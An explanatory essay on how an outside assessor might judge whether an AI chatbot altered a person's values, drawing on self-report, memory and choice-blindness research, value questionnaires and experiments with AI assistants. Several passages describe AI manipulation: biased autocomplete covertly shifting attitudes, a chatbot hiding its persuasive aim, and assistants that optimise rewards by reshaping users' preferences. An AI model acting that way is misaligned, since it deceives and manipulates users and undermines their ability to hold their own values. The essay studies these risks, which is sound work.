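# Judging from outside whether AI has altered a person's values

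## What it means for AI to alter a person's values

A person who talks with an AI system for months may come to want different things. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want) have begun to ask how anyone else could tell whether the system changed the person's values, and whether it did so acceptably. Asking the person is the natural place to start, but people can be sincere and still mistaken when they say that nothing happened, or that they reflected and changed their own minds.

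In an invented case, Mara gave to conservation charities for ten years. She has talked with a chatbot every day for the past eight months, and she now supports clearing a local forest for housing. She says she "just thought it through", but her brother suspects the chatbot influenced her. They could both be right, since Mara may have thought carefully about considerations that the chatbot chose for her.

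Her brother is an assessor, meaning someone who has to judge from outside. A clinician, a court, an employer or a researcher could also be one.

### Change, cause and subversion

His suspicion combines three questions that an assessor has to answer in order. Did Mara's values change? If so, did the chatbot cause the change? If it did, was the change a subversion, meaning that the process that produced her new values makes them not properly her own?

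People's values also change without AI. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes how people adapt their values to their circumstances. Mostly they give more weight to values they can readily act on and less to values their circumstances keep them from acting on, so people whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to value independence more. Security is an exception, because hardship makes people care about it more. If Mara lost her lease during those eight months, an assessor should expect security and housing to matter more to her now, whether or not she ever opened the chatbot.

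Now suppose the chatbot did cause the change. Perhaps Mara asked for the best case for the housing plan, got accurate figures on local rents and the state of the woodland, argued back for some weeks, and came out with different priorities. A good teacher or a frank friend can change someone in much the same way. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools that cultivate tolerance and public health campaigns against smoking openly try to change what people want. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* defines the problem on the basis that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, so an AI system can do wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. An assessor who counted every AI-caused change as damage would hold Mara for life to the values she had when she wrote her first cheque. Philosophers disagree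 about what makes a change legitimate. Some look at how the new values fit with the rest of the person's mind, and others at how the person came by them.

Concluding that AI has not altered a person's values takes as much care as concluding that it has. If the chatbot told Mara, falsely, that the forest was worthless scrub, it has misled her into a position she would otherwise reject, even though her values may not have changed. Unchanged values therefore don't prove that the chatbot treated her well. It may also have flattered and pressed her for months without influencing her at all, so signs of pressure in the conversations don't prove that her values changed.

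### Values and the things that resemble them

Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Honesty is a value in this sense because it can matter at work, in sport and at home. He sorts values into ten broad kinds and arranges them in a circle, where neighbours share a motive and opposites compete. The pursuit of power and achievement competes with concern for other people's welfare, and independence and novelty compete with order and tradition. Nearly everyone cares about all ten kinds to some degree, so a person is characterised by how they rank them.

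Attitudes, beliefs, moral judgements and preferences are easy to mistake for values. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as the death penalty or a housing plan. A belief, as the word is used here, is something the person takes to be true, for instance that rare species live in the forest. A moral judgement may be only a verdict on a single case ("the council was wrong to refuse the permit"). "Preference" is the loosest of these words. Kanwal and Tran use it for momentary urges, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and they stress that these can conflict at the same time.

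By these definitions, Mara's brother has noticed a changed attitude. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer someone's value priorities from single attitudes or opinions, because several values may underlie any one of them. In his example, a survey respondent picks freedom of speech as the most important goal for the country. That answer normally suggests tolerance, but it might come from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Mara's support for the housing could likewise come from sympathy for families without homes, a new respect for economic growth, or a mistaken picture of the forest.

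In Schwartz's circle of values, "conservation" means security, conformity and tradition, the values that favour order and resist change (Schwartz, 2022). Care for nature belongs instead to universalism, along with social justice and equality. Mara's ten years of gifts to conservation charities therefore suggest that she ranked universalism high, and her support for housing might come from the same value, with more weight now on people than on trees. Her score for universalism as a whole could stay the same through a change that her brother finds shocking.

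*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, uses an almost identical example. Someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or they might have the facts right but yield, without noticing, to pressure to put economic needs above the environment. Or their knowledge and values might both be intact, but they are short of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that fails to express those values. Sharma and colleagues count all three cases as disempowering. Only the second involves values directly, and even there they describe the resulting judgement as inauthentic to the person's values, which implies that the person still holds those values. It is harder to say how many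 such judgements it takes before the person has new values, and this is the question that matters for Mara after eight months of daily talk.

A change in someone's priorities can also be temporary. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually shifts over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement. They had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, using a prompt that named no values and barred the chatbot from advocating any or recommending a decision. The rest read a fixed AI-written text. Right after the conversations, the chatbot users put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. By the next task, which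 everyone did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The study detected no lasting change in anyone's values. Mara, though, talks to her chatbot every day, so a temporary shift might recur each time, and an assessor who questioned her just after a session could mistake it for a settled change.

### When a person is aligned, and when subverted

Alignment normally describes AI systems, but here it describes people. A person is aligned with an AI when they have come to hold the values that the AI expresses, or that its makers built it to promote. The term doesn't imply that the change was good or bad. If the chatbot consistently ranks housing above woodland and Mara has come to share that ranking because its arguments were good, she is aligned with it and nobody has wronged her.

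To call a person "subverted" is to criticize how their values changed. A chatbot that praised whatever Mara said might erode her old commitments without holding any rival ones for her to adopt, and she would then be subverted without being aligned with anything. "Altered" is a neutral word. It means that a person's values differ from their earlier ones because of an AI's influence, and it leaves open whether the process was bad and whether the person is now aligned with anything.

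Resemblance between a person's values and the AI's is therefore a poor test of whether the AI altered them. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the chatbot users moved in a common direction, but their value profiles did not become detectably more alike. Earlier research they review also found that the values a model expresses depend on the task and partly mirror the user's own. If Mara and her chatbot now agree about the forest, the chatbot may have adopted her view.

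### How the problem arose in alignment theory

Most alignment work has treated human preferences as a fixed target for a system to learn and satisfy. Wei Dai's post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, from about 2018, was an early statement of what this leaves out. Machine-learning systems can behave badly on inputs unlike their training data, and adversaries can design inputs to fool them. Dai suggested that human values probably have the same weakness, and that even a well-meant AI could trigger it. The AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could keep up. While trying to find what they like best, it might find options that parts of their minds cannot resist. It might also, at their own request, produce moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

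The other problem Dai considered neglected was deliberate corruption of people's values by AIs that serve someone else. To Dai, attack looked easier than defence because an attacker can check whether the target now accepts the desired values, which gives an AI something definite to optimise. A defender first has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and discussion, and Mara's brother has the same difficulty.

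One reader of the post asked how a person's values could be corrupted if those values are the person's standard of right and wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but replied informally that people's values make sense only in a limited range of situations and give more or less random results outside it, and that it would be odd to treat those results as what the person really wants. This reply is more an intuition than an argument, but the objection is serious, and anyone who claims that Mara's values were subverted has to answer it.

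Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed this worry mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating fast food and feeling content. She approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

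In their other main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy material or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown it at −100, but the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the act, the total over *H* steps of constant influence is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2). This is positive for any *H* above 2, so the best policy by this measure is then to convert Bob and keep him converted. He approves of every step except the first.

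Once an AI can change what people want, their later approval no longer shows that it served them. Mara is content with her new view, but we would expect that whether the AI had persuaded her fairly or subverted her values.

Judging influence by a person's initial wishes does not solve this. A system that did so would keep feeding Bob conspiracies if he started out as a believer, and Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that encourages unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them at the outset. They compared eight rules for deciding whose wishes should count. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing. They also observed that changing the story changes people's sense of what is acceptable, even when the mathematics stays the same. If the conspiracy material is replaced with exercise that Bob dreads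 and then comes to love, for instance, the influence seems kind. An assessor therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which story matches Mara's.

Another proposal is to aim at what a person would want if better informed. This works when people's wants change only because they learn something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that the proposal avoids the harder case of genuine value change, where even a fully informed person comes to want something else through drift, choice or a transformative experience.

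### The evidence an assessor can use

Nobody can observe a value directly. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences and beliefs as hidden states that an observer has to infer from what people do and say, and they add that asking can shape the answer. An assessor in Mara's case could draw on her own account, her donations and letters, and the chatbot's record of their conversations. The assessor could also use questionnaires that measure values if Mara filled one in before the eight months began.

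Each of these answers only part of the question. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations but measured mainly the potential for distortion, because a transcript often does not show what the user values or does afterwards. Experiments are better at establishing cause, but most concern something narrower than values. Among those that Rahman and colleagues review, people who wrote with help from a slanted AI model later reported attitudes that leaned the same way, and five-minute chats with a chatbot set up to shift moral judgements shifted them for two weeks. These results are group averages, so they make the brother's suspicion plausible but do not confirm it. Whether the influence was legitimate is a moral question that more data of the same kinds would not settle.

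No accepted test combines all this evidence into a finding about one person. An observer might know that Mara's donations stopped in the third month, that her conversations contain a lot of flattery, and that she sincerely denies any of it mattered, but there is no agreed rule for how much weight to give each fact.

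## What people can report about changes in their own values

Mara's brother could start by asking her what she cares about now, whether that has changed since she began using the chatbot, and why. She can answer the first question by consulting her own views. To say whether they have changed, she also has to remember what she cared about eight months ago. To say why, she has to work out what she would think today if she had never used the chatbot, which she can't do from memory because it didn't happen.

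What Mara says about the present is therefore the best evidence of the three, although people don't always have a settled view to report. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) report that in the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found people answering some survey questions almost at random from one occasion to the next, while their "symbolic" attitudes were much steadier. If Mara says housing now matters more to her than the forest, an assessor should normally believe her, and should ask again on a day when she hasn't used the chatbot in case the priority is temporary.

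### Remembering an earlier view

People's memories of what they used to think are much less reliable. In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on bussing pupils to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed the issue in small groups of people who agreed with one another, and each group also included a confederate of the experimenters who argued strongly for the other side. The students tended to move towards the confederate's position. When they tried to recall their original views, their answers were closer to their new views than to the ones they had first given. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reviews this experiment and later studies that found the same bias in other areas, including Markus's 1986 study of political opinions.

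Wolfe and Williams then tested whether it also applies to beliefs. At the start of a semester, students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Only those with fairly strong views either way could take part. Six to eleven weeks later, they read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words that either agreed or disagreed with them. They rated their belief again, then tried to recall their original rating. The first experiment had 128 students and the second had 117. In the averages below, 1 is the strongest belief on the student's original side, 5 is unsure, and anything above 5 means the student has changed sides.

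| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the opposing text in the first experiment moved by 1.79 points on average. By their own recollections they had moved by only 0.44, so those recollections left out about three-quarters of the change. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Some of this error may come from vague memory, because a student who half remembers an extreme answer will tend to guess a milder one. But students who read the agreeing text had just as much reason to remember vaguely, and their recollections were off by only about 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the others.

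Students who could list more of the text's arguments, or who recognised more of its sentences, were no more accurate about what they used to believe. Being able to explain the case for the housing plan in detail doesn't make Mara's account of her own earlier views more reliable.

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed a theory in 1989 that may explain the pattern. According to the theory, people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from their present one and adjusting for how much they think they are likely to have changed. They usually assume they have changed little, so they recall having thought much what they think now. But someone who believes she has grown as a person may recall her earlier self as more different than it was, and other research has found that people exaggerate favourable changes in their personalities. Mara could make either mistake, depending on whether she thinks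 of herself as a steady person or as someone who has recently grown.

One could fairly object that these students probably had little at stake. Few of them had children, and Wolfe and Williams chose the topic partly because they expected the students to be uncommitted. Mara gave money to conservation for ten years and is unlikely to forget that, but she could still misremember how much it mattered to her, or decide that she had only ever cared about parks for people to enjoy. Strong personal stakes don't seem to prevent the error, either. Gready and colleagues (2000) and Sharman and colleagues (2008) found that most people whose wishes about medical treatment in grave illness had changed over the years believed they had always wanted what they wanted now.

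### Explaining a view

Even if Mara remembers her earlier view correctly, her explanation of the change may be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements using common-sense theories about what usually makes someone prefer a thing, much as an onlooker would. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* points out that stage magicians depend on something similar when they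 steer a spectator to a particular option and the spectator reports a free choice.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found that people will even explain choices they never made, an effect they call choice blindness. In their first experiment, which *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

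Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard, rating 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a lightly glued slip came off onto the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to have strongly supported it. The experimenters then asked participants to read out and explain a few of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

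Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Those with extreme views on a particular statement noticed more often, but even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals.

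How often people accept a false answer varies widely between studies. Participants in *Depolarizing American voters*, who saw altered versions of their own political answers, corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another, while those in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61%. Accepting a false answer doesn't prove that a person has no real opinions. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that participants reasonably infer that, since they filled in the form, either these are their views or they made several large mistakes. False feedback can also influence people's later preferences. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes come to like the option they wrongly believe they chose.

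For this reason, Mara's brother should be careful how he questions her. If he tells her that she always loved that forest, she may agree and give reasons, whether or not it is true. Her fluency in explaining her new view is also weak evidence about where it came from, since the people in the park were fluent too.

People's explanations can still be useful. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics that accuracy depends on what was in the person's attention and how soon they report it. People can reliably say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, or just after. They go wrong when asked about causes they never attended to, or when asked so late that they have to reconstruct the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to think about position, so they could not accurately report its effect.

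On this account, Mara may be right about part of her own history. If she told a friend in the second month that a particular figure on rents had shaken her, that is much better evidence than the story she tells in the eighth month. She can probably also name some arguments she weighed, but she can't report the ones the chatbot left out, because she never considered them.

### Influence that people don't notice

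In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether AI can influence people without their noticing. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, and preregistered both by recording their plans before collecting data. Participants wrote short essays on public questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing that it should be illegal because it violates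 the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

Afterwards the participants rated their position on a five-point scale. Those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who had not. Most of its users were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them, and about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

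The researchers also showed some people the assistant's suggestions as static text, which influenced them less. They concluded that the assistant works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes also shifted among the about 30% of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words. These people had still read the suggestions while deciding what to say.

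An earlier experiment by the same research group, described in Waldron's (2023) *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, gave similar results. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and most did not notice the bias. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, thinks writing with an AI does not feel like persuasion. Mara could well have the same experience if the chatbot helps her draft her letters to the council.

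These results don't show that any particular denial is false. Calling a suggestion reasonable is different from denying that it had an effect, and someone persuaded by a good argument would call it reasonable too. The half-point shift was an average, so some participants probably didn't move at all and were right to say so. It was also a shift in attitudes rather than values. An assessor can still conclude from the experiments that people influenced by an AI will often sincerely say it had no effect.

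### Change that people report but did not undergo

People also report changes that never happened. Before Alabama's special Senate election in 2017, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely." Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think this group mostly meant that they supported him anyway. This is response substitution, in which people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked.

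To test the idea, Graham and Coppock needed accusations that their participants hadn't already heard. One concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When they asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. They also ran a randomised experiment in which only some people read about the accusation before rating their support on a seven-point scale. Although most Democrats had reported an effect, the accusation barely changed their support, presumably because few would have voted for Cornish anyway. It cut Republicans' support by two points, even though most of them had said it made no difference.

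Asking people how much they supported a candidate or policy before asking about change reduced the share who reported any change by about 10 percentage points. Graham and Coppock recommend going further, with the counterfactual format, in which people first give their present attitude and then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. Let *Y*(1) be someone's attitude with the information and *Y*(0) their attitude without it. The true effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Nobody can observe *Y*(0) in someone who already has the information, so the person supplies a guess, *G*, and the effect they believe in, *Y*(1) − *G*, is only as accurate as that guess.

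Across ten such experiments, analysed separately for Democrats and Republicans, people's answers to direct questions about change had the direction of the effect wrong in 12 cases out of 20. Their answers in the counterfactual format had it wrong in three. The counterfactual answers were still far from the experimental results in the Cornish case, where Democrats reported a drop of half a point that the experiment did not find, and Republicans reported only about half of their real drop. A later correction, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, changes a few figures but none of the conclusions.

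The counterfactual format can fail more seriously when people predict their own reactions. In *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events*, Walker and three co-authors followed the same American voters before and after a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in May 2024. Beforehand, about 10% of Trump's supporters said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. Afterwards, about 60% of his earlier supporters said the conviction had made them much more likely to vote for him. Their voting intentions hardly changed, and even those who had said they would vote for him only if he was acquitted were no more likely to abandon him after the verdict than just before it.

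Asking Mara directly about the chatbot would encourage the same substitution. If she is fond of it, she may say "no, it didn't change me" to defend it. If she has come to distrust AI companies, she may say it manipulated her when she knows only that she now dislikes it.

### What to ask, and how much to believe

An assessor should first ask Mara how much forests, affordable housing and economic growth matter to her now, and which she would sacrifice for the others. Once she has stated her current views, she has less reason to repeat them when answering later questions. Next she should write down how she would have answered before she started using the chatbot. She should do this before she sees her old letters or hears from anyone what she used to think, because either could shape what she recalls. The assessor can then compare her account with the letters. If she remembers being lukewarm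 about the forest but her letters from that time are passionate, she has probably changed without noticing.

It is worth asking about the chatbot only after that, and a counterfactual question is better: "If you hadn't used it these eight months, how strongly would you support the housing plan?" Suppose Mara puts her support at 6 out of 7 now and at 4 without the chatbot. She then believes the chatbot raised her support by two points. Her guess deserves less trust than those of Graham and Coppock's participants, who had to imagine not having seen a single piece of information. Mara has to imagine not having had months of conversation, and also what she would have read and who she would have talked to instead.

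The assessor should also ask for particulars, such as which argument moved her, when, and whom she told. Gaps in her answers are not a sign of dishonesty, since few people could fully explain how eight months of casual conversation affected their thinking. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a study of refugee hearings, describes decision-makers who assume the opposite and expect claimants to have full insight into their own thinking. One scholar it cites says that Australian hearings require claimants to be "omniscient narrators" of their own lives.

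If Mara comes to regret her new view, that is good evidence of what she wants now, but on its own it is poor evidence that the chatbot was responsible. Her report of influence deserves more weight if she made it before her brother suggested it, and if it includes details that someone else can check, such as that the chatbot kept calling the forest "scrub" after she had told it about the owls. It also deserves more weight if it is awkward for her. Barari et al. (2025), who used the counterfactual format to study reactions to Trump's indictments, note that people usually overstate change in the direction they already lean. If Mara still supports the housing plan and says that the chatbot pushed her into it, she is less likely to be using the question to express her opinion of the plan.

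Her actual statement, that she "just thought it through", has none of these features. She would probably say it if the chatbot had not influenced her or had persuaded her fairly. She might well also say it if the chatbot had subverted her values, because people rarely notice when this happens and can easily find reasons for what they now think. The statement could be true in all three cases.

Suppose the chance of her saying it is 90% if the chatbot had no influence and 80% if it subverted her values. Hearing it then multiplies the odds of no influence against subversion by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so an assessor who began at 50–50 should move to roughly 53–47 in favor of no influence. Suppose also that she would volunteer a specific, checkable complaint about pressure in 10% of cases of subversion and 2% of cases without influence. Such a complaint would multiply the odds of subversion by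 five. If she makes no complaint, the odds of no influence rise only by a factor of 0.98/0.90, again about 1.1, so her brother learns very little from the fact that she hasn't complained.

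## Comparing a person's values before and after

If Mara had filled in a values questionnaire before she first used the chatbot, she could fill it in again now, and her brother could compare the answers instead of relying on her memory. A difference wouldn't be enough to show that her values had changed, because people's scores vary from one occasion to the next even when their values stay the same.

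### Measuring values

Schwartz's most detailed questionnaire, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), contains 57 one-sentence descriptions of what matters to an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people for *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021). The items never use the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people may not have put their values into words, but they compare themselves with others all the time.

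Three descriptions cover each of 19 values, which divide Schwartz's original ten more finely. Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, splits universalism into tolerance of people who are different, concern for equality and justice, and preservation of nature. This would help with Mara. If her concern shifted from forests to people without homes, her total for universalism might not change, but her nature score would fall and her justice score would rise. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports a reliability of .87 for the nature items, where 1 would be perfect, against .59 for humility. These figures show how closely a person's answers to the items agree on a single occasion, but not how steady those answers are over time.

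Some people rate nearly everything highly. To correct for this, researchers subtract a person's average rating across all the items from their rating of each value. The result shows how important the value is to that person compared with their other values. Suppose Mara used to give the nature items an average of 5 and all 57 items an average of 4. If she now gives the nature items 5 and all the items an average of 4.5, her relative score for nature has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though her rating of nature hasn't changed. Borg and Bardi show that a person's average rating can itself be meaningful, so an assessor should also look at the raw ratings.

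### How much values normally change

Adults' values are fairly stable. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, cites earlier findings that, among people not going through any particular upheaval, value scores correlate at about .90 over a month and .60 over two years. A correlation of .60 means that people who start one standard deviation above the average will, on average, be 0.6 standard deviations above it two years later.

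Bardi and colleagues followed school and university students for between three months and a year, and found correlations of .48 to .76 between earlier and later scores, depending on the value. Among 135 Australian adults, who answered a different questionnaire twice, two years apart, the correlations were only .26 to .58. Adults who had been through more life-changing events, such as the death of a spouse, changed more, although the relationship was weak (r = .25). When one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise slightly too, while opposing values tended to fall. A jump in one score without these related changes is therefore a little more likely to be noise.

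These correlations can't detect a change that everyone shares. They measure whether people keep their places relative to one another, so if a popular chatbot moved all its users half a point in the same direction, the correlation would stay the same.

There is little evidence over longer periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that followed adults over time, most for three years or less. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two long German studies and found that adults' values keep developing, but more slowly than young people's. Results also depend heavily on the questionnaire. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, a nine-year study with a different questionnaire, found correlations of only .13 to .23.

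### Finding a baseline afterwards

Few people have a dated values questionnaire. Mara might have filled one in for a research panel or a career adviser, so her brother should ask. She would need to have completed it shortly before she started using the chatbot. If it were five years old, her values could have changed for ordinary reasons in the more than four years before she started.

Failing that, someone who knew her well could fill in the PVQ-RR as they think she would have answered a year ago. People's ratings of an acquaintance's values tend to be stable over time, which is encouraging, but so would the ratings of someone who never updates their picture of a friend. A friend who moved away last year and hasn't heard about the forest would be a better choice than her brother, who already suspects a change.

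Mara could also fill it in herself as she thinks she would have answered then, but people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones, so the comparison would probably understate any change. Her old letters and donations don't have that problem, but they are harder to turn into a ranking of values. A cheque to a conservation charity, for example, doesn't show what she would have given up for the forest. The average scores of people her age are an even weaker baseline, because she may never have been typical.

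Her priorities could also be compared before and after a few weeks without the chatbot. If they moved back towards conservation, the earlier shift was probably temporary. If they didn't, she might have changed for good, or she might not have changed at all.

### A shift that had gone by the next task

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows why the timing of the second measurement matters. Discussing a dilemma with a chatbot moved people towards personal interests, but only briefly. The experiment had three rounds, each with a different third of the PVQ-RR and a new dilemma that set personal interests against obligations to others. One dilemma was about a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner didn't want to live. Another was about a 23-year-old who wanted to move out but provided most of the care for a younger sibling.

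Only the second round involved AI, with fifty people using each of the three chatbots and fifty reading the fixed text. The main outcome was a personal-focus score:

(4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers power and achievement, and self-transcendence covers concern for other people and for nature. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 show how many items measured each set of values. A score of zero means that personal and social values have equal weight, and all four groups started slightly on the social side.

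After the conversations, personal focus had risen more among chatbot users than among the readers, by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) for ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) for Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) for Gemini. After the third round, the differences from the readers were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

That gap closed because the chatbot users' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third rounds, while the readers' scores, which had been rising slowly throughout, rose by another 0.11. Some of the chatbot users' remaining change probably came from writing advice and answering the questions again. Without the readers for comparison, it might have been mistaken for a small lasting effect of the conversations. In the third round, however, the strength of people's priorities varied less among the ChatGPT and Gemini users than among the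 readers.

The results also show how relative scores can mislead. The chatbot users' relative score for self-transcendence fell, mostly because they gave higher ratings overall, and especially to self-enhancement. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence hardly changed, so they had come to care more about success without reporting a comparable loss of concern for others. If Mara's relative score for nature fell, an assessor would need to check her raw ratings to see whether she cared less about forests or more about something else.

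Rahman and colleagues can't tell whether the back-and-forth caused the shift. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, so people may have shifted simply because they had more time to think. The experiment also covered only one session about other people's dilemmas, so it doesn't show what months of talking about one's own life would do.

The conversations changed people's momentary priorities but apparently not their lasting ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 seem to have had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which security became more important to people after the attacks, then fell back to its earlier level of importance. Bardi and Goodwin count any change in someone's questionnaire ratings, however brief, as value change. That definition is convenient for research, but Mara's brother wants to know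 whether she will still rank housing above the forest next month.

The effects of a brief influence can last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, which still had detectable effects four weeks later. A temporary shift can also have permanent results, for instance if Mara writes to the council while it lasts.

### A shift that lasted two weeks

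*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a chatbot that tried to persuade people. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment each deserved. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating without revealing that aim. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

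The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It therefore always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. This is regression to the mean. Someone who would normally rate an act 7 might happen to rate it 8 today, and will probably give a lower rating next time. If researchers pick out ratings because they are high, they pick out many that are high by chance. The expected second rating is

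mean + *r* × (first rating − mean)

where *r* is the reliability of the ratings. The average first rating among the people who completed the follow-up was 6.06. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, which is illustrative, the formula gives the figures in the third column below. The other columns show the actual averages for the 26 people who had ratings pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up.

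| Direction of persuasion | First rating | Expected from regression alone | Just after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.21 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Towards strictness | 3.19 | 3.77 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

On these assumptions, regression would account for almost three-quarters of the immediate move towards leniency and just under half of the move towards strictness. These shares depend heavily on the reliability. Regression alone would produce the whole move towards leniency if the reliability were about 0.73, but it would produce the whole move towards strictness only if the reliability were as low as 0.56.

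Teng and colleagues checked for regression by splitting the control ratings at 5 in the same way. Five minutes later, the control ratings had not moved significantly in either direction, but the ratings the chatbot tried to change had moved. This is good evidence that the chatbot caused the immediate shift. It also suggests that 0.8 is too low for a five-minute gap, perhaps because people remember the number they gave.

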